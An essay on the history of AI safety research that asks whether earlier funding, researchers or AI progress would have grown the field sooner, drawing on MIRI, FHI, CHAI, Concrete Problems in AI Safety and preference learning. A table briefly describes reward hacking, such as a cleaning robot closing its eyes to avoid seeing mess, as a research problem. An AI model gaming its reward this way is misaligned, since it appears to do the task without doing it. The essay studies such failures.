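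MIRI had partly chosen this position, however. Soares and Fallenstein deliberately left out subjects that other researchers were already studying, such as methods for proving that a program is correct. This made sense for a small institute that wanted to add something new, but it removed problems that outsiders would have recognised. The agenda therefore covers only the problems MIRI thought most neglected, a much narrower set than those a newcomer could have worked on.

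In May, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would work mainly on a new machine learning agenda for at least the next year. It gave as its reason recent progress in deep learning, which suggested that fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be powerful and general. One of the agenda's eight problems was how a system that had seen 100 burritos could make more of them without producing odd cases, such as extremely small ones. MIRI expected the agenda to make it easier to work with machine learning researchers.

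The change supports the idea that AI progress supplied research problems, because MIRI already had the staff and the money. But MIRI did little work on these problems. Key researchers left, and those who stayed mostly didn't find the problems tractable enough to concentrate on, so the list of problems was of limited use.

### Familiar tasks for machine learning researchers

The following month, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that they considered ready for experiments. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and proposed experiments that a newcomer could start with. Four of the six authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley.

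| Problem | How the robot might go wrong | Suggested first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Move a block past randomly placed vases |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Simulated worlds where an agent can distort what it perceives |
| Scalable oversight (learning from limited supervision) | Throws out something valuable because it cannot ask about every object | Learn a simple control task with a reward in only 10% of attempts |
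| Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Toy worlds with dangers that a careful agent can predict |
| Distributional shift (conditions unlike those in training) | Uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | A speech recogniser that can tell when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech |

A doctoral student could try these experiments with existing methods and submit the results to an ordinary conference, without having to believe that AI might destroy humanity. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which could lead to needless speculation. The paper therefore made the subject both more respectable and easier to work on, and either change could explain any growth that followed.

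Amodei and colleagues also suggested why researchers had studied some of these problems so little. Side effects are much more likely in a complex environment, and a system may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way. This is the best argument that workable problems were scarce, because it explains why they would be. Researchers can't easily experiment on a failure that existing systems are too simple to produce.

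A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train a system on a goal that nobody could write down as a formula. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, but it is hard to write a reward formula for something like a backflip. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which looked better. A neural network learned to predict a reward *r* for each moment, using the rule

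P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, for example, the network predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The system then trained on the predicted rewards while people went on comparing new clips. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

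Most of the test tasks were Atari games and robot simulations that reinforcement learning researchers already used, which made the work attractive to newcomers. They could try a new method on the same tasks and compare it with ordinary training on the true score. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) added a set of small test environments based on similar problems. Two standard algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed when that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. Neither algorithm had a way to handle such omissions, so newcomers could see exactly what needed improving.

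### Publications before and after 2016

Publications started rising before 2016, which counts against the idea that these papers ended a shortage of problems. Juric and colleagues date the rise from 2015, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that began with 128 papers, found that publishing on the narrower subject of value alignment also began in earnest around then. The FLI grants can't easily explain the start either, since Farquhar assumed that the winners spent none of the money in 2015. Earlier progress in deep learning and the reception of *Superintelligence* are better candidates.

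In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel give the most relevant count, 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020. They left out papers that would probably have been written without concern about the safety of transformative AI, which removes most relabelled work. They couldn't explain the fall, which may be due to missing papers, and adding blog posts would turn it into a rise. The database has no reliable coverage before 2016, so it can't show what changed that year. Even so, finding fewer than 100 papers a year several years after *Concrete Problems* suggests that ready-made problems didn't bring in many people by themselves.

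Broader counts show faster growth. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), ETO found that safety publications grew by about a third each year, from about 1,800 in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022. Much of this research had immediate uses. Juric and colleagues found that interpretability contributed most to the growth up to 2019, and that practical applications in areas such as transport and medicine drove the fastest-growing subjects. Reward hacking was also on the 2016 list but was only starting to emerge as a research topic. Researchers seem to have wanted problems that were both useful and workable.

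After 2022, the number of safety papers grew much faster than the staff of safety organisations. Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at ten conferences rose eightfold between 2023 and 2025, while *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports that the number of technical staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025. Either these staff became several times as productive or, more plausibly, many of the new papers came from people outside the organisations, who now had language models to study. AI research as a whole was also expanding. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports moderate growth in papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2021 and faster growth from 2022.

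Growth also varied widely between countries. ETO's Research Almanac shows that yearly safety articles rose by 66% in the United States and 119% in Britain between 2019 and 2024, but by 365% in China and 1,481% in India. The field's best-known donors gave mainly to American and British groups, so their money is unlikely to explain the faster growth elsewhere. This is good evidence that something other than safety grants drove the overall increase. But ETO's definition covers a lot of ordinary research on reliable AI, and the number of people working to prevent a catastrophe could have changed at a different rate.

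### Problems that needed no modern system

Some useful research could have started much earlier. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a method for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals from the person's behavior. By 2005, Ng and Pieter Abbeel were studying how a machine could learn from expert demonstrations instead of exploring for itself, and *Concrete Problems* cites their work as one approach to safe exploration. Abbeel later became a researcher at CHAI. A donor in 2005 could have funded more students for such researchers, though most of them would have considered the work robotics or machine learning and might not have wanted to call it safety.

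Learning from human preferences was not new in 2017 either. Christiano and colleagues followed the same basic approach as a 2012 paper, and largely took their way of asking people for comparisons from another 2012 paper. The first paper's method for learning a reward worked on small problems with at most four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and relied on hand-coded features. The 2017 version handled dozens of degrees of freedom, but it used training methods published in 2015 and 2016, so nobody could have produced it much sooner. Still, the early work on toy problems carried over, contrary to the argument that had worried Karnofsky.

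The field's own researchers had also described some of the problems. *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, discussed how to make an AI system avoid large side effects. Four years later, Amodei and colleagues cited it as an informal discussion of the first problem on their list. The block-and-vases experiment needs only a toy simulation, and much older learning methods could probably have handled a simple version. Judging by the piece's title, Armstrong lacked people to help him.

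Setting out problems clearly is itself research that donors can fund. If *Concrete Problems* had taken each of its six authors three months, it would have cost $450,000 at Farquhar's rough figure of $300,000 a year for an industry researcher, about a fifteenth of what FLI awarded in 2015. One of the FLI grants supported Christiano, and the paper grew partly out of informal posts that he and Jacob Steinhardt had already written. At least some of the research problems available in 2016 therefore came from funding and from people who had been thinking about safety for some time.

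But a donor who had paid for a similar list in 2000 would have got one about the AI of that time. *Concrete Problems* mentions a proposal, by then more than 20 years old, for researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. The proposal dealt mainly with classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of steps to reach a goal, and it has little connection with the experiments in the table. Some early work would have carried over, as the research on preferences did, but a donor couldn't have known which. Before deep learning, there were probably enough workable problems for a few dozen more researchers, though not for the hundreds who joined later.

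Farquhar wrote in 2017 that the field needed more senior investigators within the AI community to take the *Concrete Problems* agenda forward. If he was right, the field still had too few senior researchers to supervise work after *Concrete Problems* had listed problems to study.

### Telling the two versions apart

If AI progress helped AI safety mainly by supplying systems to study, research that needs those systems should have grown while policy work and pure theory changed little. All three should have grown if it helped mainly by attracting money, recruits and respect.

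The available evidence favours a common cause. Juric and colleagues found hardly any work on AI policy before 2018 and strong growth afterwards, although research on regulation doesn't require experiments on neural networks. Non-technical staff also increased fivefold in the three years in which technical staff doubled, though the true increases were probably smaller. The review of value alignment found no clear trend in the balance between papers on theory and papers that developed a technique. If better systems had mainly made experiments possible, the balance should have shifted towards techniques. However, AI progress may have created workable policy problems too, since it is easier to write rules for a product that exists.

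A sudden change in access to AI models would be a better test. When a company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, some researchers can study it at once, though their funding and colleagues' opinions have not changed. If they move into safety within the next year, they probably had lacked something to work on. Researchers at the company that built the model had access earlier, so they would be a useful comparison. If safety work rose at the company before the release and then rose similarly in universities after it, money or reputation would be a hard way to explain the pattern.

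The few people whom donors paid before deep learning had plenty of open questions to work on. MIRI's 2014 agenda contained six broad topics, and two years later MIRI still had only seven research fellows. It is less clear whether the questions were worth answering, since most of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy consulted in 2016 were unimpressed by the results. People who agree with those reviewers will see MIRI's record as a sign that good problems were scarce, while those who value its theory will conclude that MIRI could have used many more researchers.

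## The argument that earlier money alone would have built the field sooner

MIRI's few researchers had more open questions than they could study, and several wealthy people already knew about their work. It is tempting to conclude that a few million dollars in 2005 would have built the field years earlier, even if the available people, the subject's reputation and the state of AI had all stayed as they were. That conclusion depends on five premises:

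1. A donor could have given without the endorsement of experts.
2. The organisations that existed could have turned the money into more researchers.
3. Capable people would have joined a subject with low standing.
4. They would have stayed and trained others.
5. Their work would have carried over to later AI.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five premises, which gives 17% if each is 70% likely, would underrate the argument because most of the premises are matters of degree. If only half the recruits had stayed, for instance, the field would still have grown, but more slowly. The premises also depend on one another, since a subject that attracts capable people is more likely to keep them.

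### What donors paid for before 2015

Thiel began to support MIRI in the winter of 2005–06 by matching donations up to $100,000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI had been tiny until then, and from 2002 to 2004 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. *SIAI*, an outsider's examination of MIRI's tax filings for 2002 to 2009, concluded that MIRI was worth supporting. But Thiel and a few other large donors supplied most of the revenue, and MIRI would have had to cut back if it had lost one of them. In the year to February 2011 Thiel gave about $250,000, between a third and a half of MIRI's income. That winter Tallinn and Edwin Evans offered to match donations up to $125,000.

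The money paid for few researchers. When Karnofsky interviewed MIRI's staff in February 2011, they named five people, apart from visitors, who were writing papers or books. Over a third of the budget, about $15,000 a month, went on a programme that brought visiting fellows to live and work with the staff for a few months. By August 2015 Karnofsky's organisation put MIRI's annual budget at about $1 million, twice the 2011 figure. MIRI had seven research fellows in 2016. The two counts of researchers aren't strictly comparable, and salaries may have risen, but the number of researchers did not double with the budget.

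Some of the early money also went towards building AI rather than making it safe. MIRI's first big project, cancelled in 2003, was Flare, a programming language meant to help create a superhuman AI. In 2008 a MIRI grant helped found OpenCog, an attempt to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, who was also MIRI's director of research. Google paid for 11 interns to work on OpenCog that summer. In 2005 MIRI still aimed to build a friendly AI itself, so a larger gift that year could easily have paid for more projects like these.

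FHI is stronger evidence for the value of early money. It opened in 2005 as part of a new school at Oxford that the technology author James Martin had paid for. By April 2014 it had added a programme on the impacts of future technology and a collaboration with the insurer Amlin, according to Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a call about how much more money FHI could use. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, and the book did more than anything else to change Karnofsky's mind. So a donor did buy legitimacy for AI safety, probably without intending to. But it took nine years, and by the time the book came out, deep learning had already made people take AI more seriously.

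### Donors without endorsements

Thiel, Tallinn and Martin all gave before AI researchers had endorsed the subject, so the first premise is true of some donors. It is less clear whether any of them would have given enough. Thiel could have afforded far more than $250,000 a year, but he may have thought MIRI had no good use for it or preferred other causes. Donors who don't need anyone's approval to give can also stop at any time. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel seems to have stopped giving to AI safety after 2015, around when the subject was becoming respectable.

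The premise is weaker for donors who rely on experts, as Karnofsky did. In Open Philanthropy's account of his changed views, he asked whether he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have. He thought that on the whole the answer was no, because he had been persuaded by new observations rather than by finding an error in his reasoning. But he accepted that others had educated themselves better in a similar amount of time, and he hoped to recognise the next such cause faster.

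If his account is right, an equally careful donor in 2005 would probably have waited too. Only a donor unusually confident in their own judgement would have given millions, and they would have had few experts to consult when MIRI proposed something like OpenCog.

### Turning gifts into researchers

In February 2011 MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money, which counts heavily against the second premise. But MIRI was short of money by the end of that year. *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* asked readers for donations, and one reader replied that what MIRI had told Karnofsky was not a good sign. Someone else called the answers in that interview problematic. By then MIRI had published a strategic plan. It could evidently have used the remaining $80,000, but that does not show it could have used several million.

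Muehlhauser (2012), in *Q&A #2 with Luke Muehlhauser, Machine Intelligence Research Institute Executive Director*, gave a fuller answer soon after becoming MIRI's head. He wanted top mathematicians in funded posts secure enough for them to devote their careers to the problem. Even ten of them on academic salaries would cost tens of millions of dollars over a decade, and MIRI would have to compete for them with hedge funds, Google and the US National Security Agency. To raise that much, MIRI would first have to build up its recruitment and research slowly, through conferences, online writing and early papers. He thought this groundwork would cost between $500,000 and $3 million a year, and that more money would bring more progress.

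The upper figure is six times what MIRI spent in 2011, so its director believed it could use much more. But he had an incentive to say so, and he was describing preparations for hiring rather than people waiting for posts. If he was right that recruitment could only grow slowly, a sudden large gift would have gone unspent for some years.

The visiting fellows programme is some evidence for the premise. It was cheap, and the donations it brought in nearly covered its cost. Taking on promising outsiders sometimes worked very well. For example, Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running MIRI by November. If the programme had begun in 2005 instead of 2009, the four extra years would have cost about $720,000.

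However, MIRI would still have had to find the early fellows. Many of the actual fellows discovered MIRI through Less Wrong, which opened in February 2009. Yudkowsky had said in April 2003 that MIRI needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract them. In April 2009 he finished the essays that eventually attracted them. More money might have bought him an editor or freed him from other duties, but MIRI was already paying him to write.

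### Recruiting for a subject with low standing

MIRI paid its full-time staff between $36,000 and $80,000 in 2011, so its early record is not evidence of what competitive pay would have achieved. Some sympathisers had better offers. MIRI's staff told Karnofsky that a friend of their community had joined Google's team working on general AI, and that another might follow. In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn reported that the team's lead developer had told an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit he was right. If a donor had matched Google's pay, one or two people like these might have worked on safety, whatever their colleagues thought of it.

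Yudkowsky later said that paying people had not worked well. In June 2022 a Less Wrong user called P. asked whether anyone had tried to persuade Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to work on alignment. P. quoted a comment in which Yudkowsky said that MIRI would gladly pay Tao, but that his advisers always told him people like Tao could not be paid to work on problems that didn't interest them. Yudkowsky said that experience with university professors had already confirmed this. He gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how many professors MIRI approached, how much it offered or when.

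One reader answered with examples of distinguished people who had moved. A mathematician who had helped solve a famous sphere-packing problem left MIT for a hedge fund, and Huawei had recruited four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Scott Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, had written that he might spend a year on alignment for $500,000, and within days announced he would do so at OpenAI.

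Money may not have been the main motive in any of these cases. Finance and telecommunications also carried no stigma, and safety research had lost most of its stigma by 2022. A professor asked to move into safety research in 2005 would have had to risk their reputation as well as change subject, and might have wanted much more money or refused any amount.

MIRI's difficulty in hiring could also have been its own fault. *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a collection of comments from 2022, argues that MIRI had hardly tried the ordinary methods. On its website, MIRI told would-be research fellows to attend a workshop first, go to several local meetings and publish new ideas on its forum. The last workshop one reader could find was in 2018, and the nearest local group to Tao's office was six hours away by car. The same reader estimated that a specialist recruitment firm would charge $50,000 to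 $100,000 per hire.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that MIRI had massive funding and was desperate for more useful research, and asked why people with no interest in the subject weren't already sending in good proofs in the hope of a well-paid job. That is a fair question about 2022, although one reader had never heard that MIRI had well-paid research posts to fill. MIRI still held $16.5 million in assets in 2024, about two and a half years' spending, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, though by then it worked mostly on advocacy. MIRI's case shows that a rich organisation can stay small for years, but not whether MIRI would have grown with a better recruiter.

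### Whether a donor could recognise good researchers

Even if many capable people would have taken the money, a donor would still have had to pick them out from the other applicants. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explained this problem in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020). He argues that Jeff Bezos could probably cure cancer in five years by spending a billion dollars in the right way. But even if someone knows the right way, Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly believe they know it. Wentworth concludes that money can't buy expertise when the buyer can't recognise it.

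Yudkowsky goes further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he says he thinks a billion dollars would produce mostly noise and drown out what little progress people were making elsewhere. He also rejects paying famous scientists $5 million each to switch to alignment. They made their names in fields where people can quickly tell which results are good, and he expects most of them to do worse without that feedback. Neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He has slightly more hope for large prizes for good work already done. Prizes remove the need to predict who will succeed, but someone still has to judge the results, and researchers need another income in the meantime.

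These arguments are about quality. They are consistent with the claim that money would have increased the headcount, but if they are right, headcount is a poor measure of what the money would have achieved.

A simple calculation shows how much a donor's poor judgement would cost. Let *q* be the share of applicants who would do good work, and let *a* be the chance that the donor judges any one applicant correctly. The share of good researchers among those the donor accepts is

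*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*))

In an invented example, one applicant in ten is good and a donor judges applicants correctly 80% of the time, so 31% of those accepted are good. If each researcher costs $150,000 a year, the donor spends about $490,000 a year for each good one. If high pay attracts so many opportunists that only one applicant in 50 is good, that figure rises to about $2 million, more than the $1.5 million the donor would spend by choosing at random from the original applicants. Money can still buy good research in this example, but at about four times the original price.

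Bad choices are worse than this if they do harm, as Yudkowsky believes, or if they lead to more bad researchers. A weak researcher whom a donor mistakes for a good one may become a supervisor and train others in the same way. That danger was greatest in 2005, when one or two bad appointments would have made up a large part of the field.

Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how hard it is to recognise good work. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also from 2022, he argues that in almost all research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. He was discussing whether people could check research by AI systems, but the point applies equally to donors. He also writes that society has put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI probably could not have solved most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. MIRI's failures are therefore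 weak evidence of what better researchers could have done with the same money. He agrees with Yudkowsky that many alignment projects make no progress on the main difficulties.

Open Philanthropy was still uncertain about MIRI's research in 2016, even after asking outside experts, which supports Wentworth's view more than Christiano's. But theory like MIRI's may be unusually hard to assess, whereas anyone can see whether a simulated robot has learned to do a backflip.

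A donor can also leave the choice to people who know the subject. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment* (2023) proposes almost the same offer that Yudkowsky had dismissed, about $5 million for a year's work. The offer might go to any Fields medallist, or to anyone a panel of leading safety researchers would most like on their team. A donor could have assembled such a panel in 2023, but in 2005 there was hardly anyone to put on it. A donor who let MIRI's staff choose in 2005 would have got more people who thought like the staff.

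### Staying and teaching

MIRI's early leaders did not stay long. Its executive director, Tyler Emerson, left in 2009, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010. Michael Vassar, who became president in 2009, left in 2012 to found a medical advice company. But some people who left MIRI kept working on the subject. By August 2015 Muehlhauser was an analyst at GiveWell, and he later studied how young fields grow for Open Philanthropy. Amy Willey Labenz, who rose from intern to chief operating officer, later organised conferences for the effective altruism movement.

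But all these people were managers or organisers, and the fourth premise is about people who could teach research. An independent institute had little to offer such teachers. It could not award doctorates, so a trainee who spent three years there left without a qualification. A supervisor with a university post could take new students every year, while one at MIRI could take them only when donors had paid for another place.

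In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that he tried very hard to train a replacement before his health got worse, and that after 21 years nobody else could have written his list of the dangers without prompting. If the most experienced person in the field could not train one successor in two decades, a growth rule in which each supervisor trains one every five years looks very optimistic.

Christiano thinks this is the wrong test. He thinks the list mostly reflects Yudkowsky's interests, and that other people have written more careful arguments about more important difficulties. He mentions an Alignment Research Center report that describes at least ten similarly important problems. By that standard the field did produce new leaders, though most of them had trained elsewhere. Christiano worked at OpenAI before he founded the centre.

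### Whether early work would have lasted

In May 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that working on AI safety then was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He expected researchers to develop new tools for thinking about intelligence that would make MIRI's work irrelevant. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, suspected that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were too vague to apply to whatever people eventually built. Tallinn compared the task to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off.

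Tallinn accepted that the work might be useless, but he thought doing nothing would be much worse. He knew of only two to five research groups that took safety seriously, depending on how one counted.

They were both partly right. MIRI's theory of programs that rewrite their own code has little connection with how companies train modern systems. But Tallinn also told Karnofsky that a powerful AI must have no harmful side effects, and that researchers should develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a system down if it behaved unexpectedly. Five years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei helped to write, listed side effects as its first problem and proposed similar tripwires.

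The size of the field depends more on whether the researchers would have stayed in it than on whether their papers would have lasted. Someone who started in 2006 on a theory that led nowhere would have had nine years' experience of thinking about safety by 2015, and could then have learned deep learning. This is probably the best defence of the fifth premise. The main evidence against it is that MIRI's own team did little work on the machine learning problems it took up in 2016, which suggests that people who join a field to work on one kind of problem may not want to work on another.

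### A dated example

The growth rule for supervisors can turn these doubts into years. Suppose that in 2005 the field had two supervisors, each of whom could take three researchers, and that a donor would pay for everyone they could supervise. After *t* years the number of supervised places is

6 × (1 + *kp*)^(*t*/5)

where *kp* is the number of new supervisors whom each existing one produces in five years. If *kp* is 1, the number of supervisors doubles every five years and there are 12 places by 2010. The combined budgets of MIRI and FHI in 2014 would have paid for about 12 researchers at $150,000 each, so the field reaches that size four years sooner.

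Low standing could change this a lot. If it halves the share of trainees who become supervisors, the number of supervisors grows by only 50% every five years, and the field reaches 12 places in mid-2013, about half a year sooner. If supervisors double every five years and eight professors also join in 2010, there are 36 places that year, and filling them would cost $5.4 million a year.

| Case | Places in 2010 | Date of 12 places | Supervisors in 2014 | Places in 2014 |
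|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors double every five years | 12 | 2010 | 7 | 21 |
| Low standing halves the share who become supervisors | 9 | mid-2013 | 4 | 12 |
| Supervisors double, and eight professors join in 2010 | 36 | 2010 | 21 | 63 |

The earlier example with 18 supervised places assumed six supervisors in 2014, between the first two cases. A field that grew steadily from two supervisors in 2005 to six in 2014 would have had 12 places in late 2010, just over three years sooner than it actually did.

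The "unlimited" money in each case is a modest sum that Thiel could have paid. Paying for the researchers costs about $6.5 million between 2005 and 2010 in the first case, and reaching 12 places in mid-2013 costs about $11 million in the second.

The four-year lead in reaching 12 researchers would also shrink over time. In the first case, the field has money for 21 researchers in 2014, while the actual budgets would have paid for 12. If it kept that proportional advantage and then grew by 21% a year, it would reach each later size about three years sooner, or 1.7 years sooner if it grew by 40% a year. In the second case, the lead would be about four months, or two months at the faster rate.

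The result depends heavily on the number of supervisors in 2005, which nobody knows. With three instead of two, the field in the first case would have 12 places by early 2007, seven years sooner. With only one, it would not reach 12 places until 2015, and the money would have brought no gain by 2014. The 2005 count could be one or three depending on whether Yudkowsky, Bostrom and perhaps one colleague counted as able to train others.

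The example assumes that a suitable person with a workable problem to study is available for every place. If there were only 40 willing recruits, as in the earlier example, at least 23 of the 63 places in the third case would stay empty. The example also assumes that no supervisors leave and that all researchers are equally good. These assumptions make early money look more useful than it would have been.

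The result also depends on the salary. At $75,000 a year, which is closer to what MIRI paid in 2011, the 2014 budgets would have covered 23 researchers. Six supervisors could have taken on only 18, so money would no longer have been the constraint in 2014.

However, the example also leaves out some ways money could have helped more. A donor could have paid for assistants and written courses. If these had let each supervisor take four people instead of three, and the number of supervisors had still doubled every five years, the field would have had 12 places by the end of 2007. A donor could also have tried to recruit experienced researchers from other fields. Adding such researchers makes the most difference in the example.

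### Three ways to start earlier

Earlier money alone is only one way the field's history might have gone differently. A donor might instead have supported a senior academic, or AI researchers might have accepted the subject without donors funding it.

A donor in 2005 with only money to offer would have had to give mostly to MIRI and FHI. The dated example suggests that the field would then have reached its 2014 size between a few months and four years sooner. The lower end seems more likely, because MIRI had few recruits before Less Wrong opened and was still helping to build general AI in 2008. Its research staff also grew by only about 40% between 2011 and 2016, while its budget doubled. FHI might have used the money better, because an Oxford post was easier for a cautious academic to accept.

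Supporting a senior academic, most obviously Stuart Russell, could have achieved more. The third edition of his and Norvig's textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky. A donor who noticed this could have offered him a centre in 2010, rather than in 2016 when CHAI was founded. At $1.1 million a year, the rate of CHAI's founding grant, the centre would have cost more than twice MIRI's whole budget and over four times what Thiel was giving. The first doctoral students to start after CHAI received its grant graduated in 2022, so students at an equivalent centre might have graduated in 2016, just as Open Philanthropy was looking for people to fund.

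That would have brought the centre's trainees into the field six years sooner. But a mention in a textbook doesn't show that Russell would have agreed to lead a centre. His best-known public warnings began only in 2014, and his colleagues might not have followed him in 2010. If there was an even chance that he would have agreed, the expected gain was three years. The centre would also have had fewer experiments to run, because deep learning had barely begun to show what it could do.

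A centre like this would have removed the shortage of supervisors, and money would then have been the constraint again. Eight full-time professors could supervise 24 researchers, but $1.1 million a year would pay for only seven researchers at $150,000 each, or 11 at CHAI's estimated cost of $100,000.

The third possibility is that something like the 2015 open letter could have appeared in 2010 without any new donors. MIRI's $500,000 a year would still have paid for only about three researchers at $150,000 each. Professors could have moved some of their own students to safety problems at no extra cost and might have applied for ordinary research grants. Those grants would probably have been slow to come, since even Russell's 2016 application to the National Science Foundation seems to have failed.

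This situation also seems unlikely to have lasted, since large donors followed soon after the real conference in Puerto Rico. If leading AI researchers had endorsed AI safety in 2010, donors would probably have followed within about a year, but training new supervisors would still have taken five or six years.
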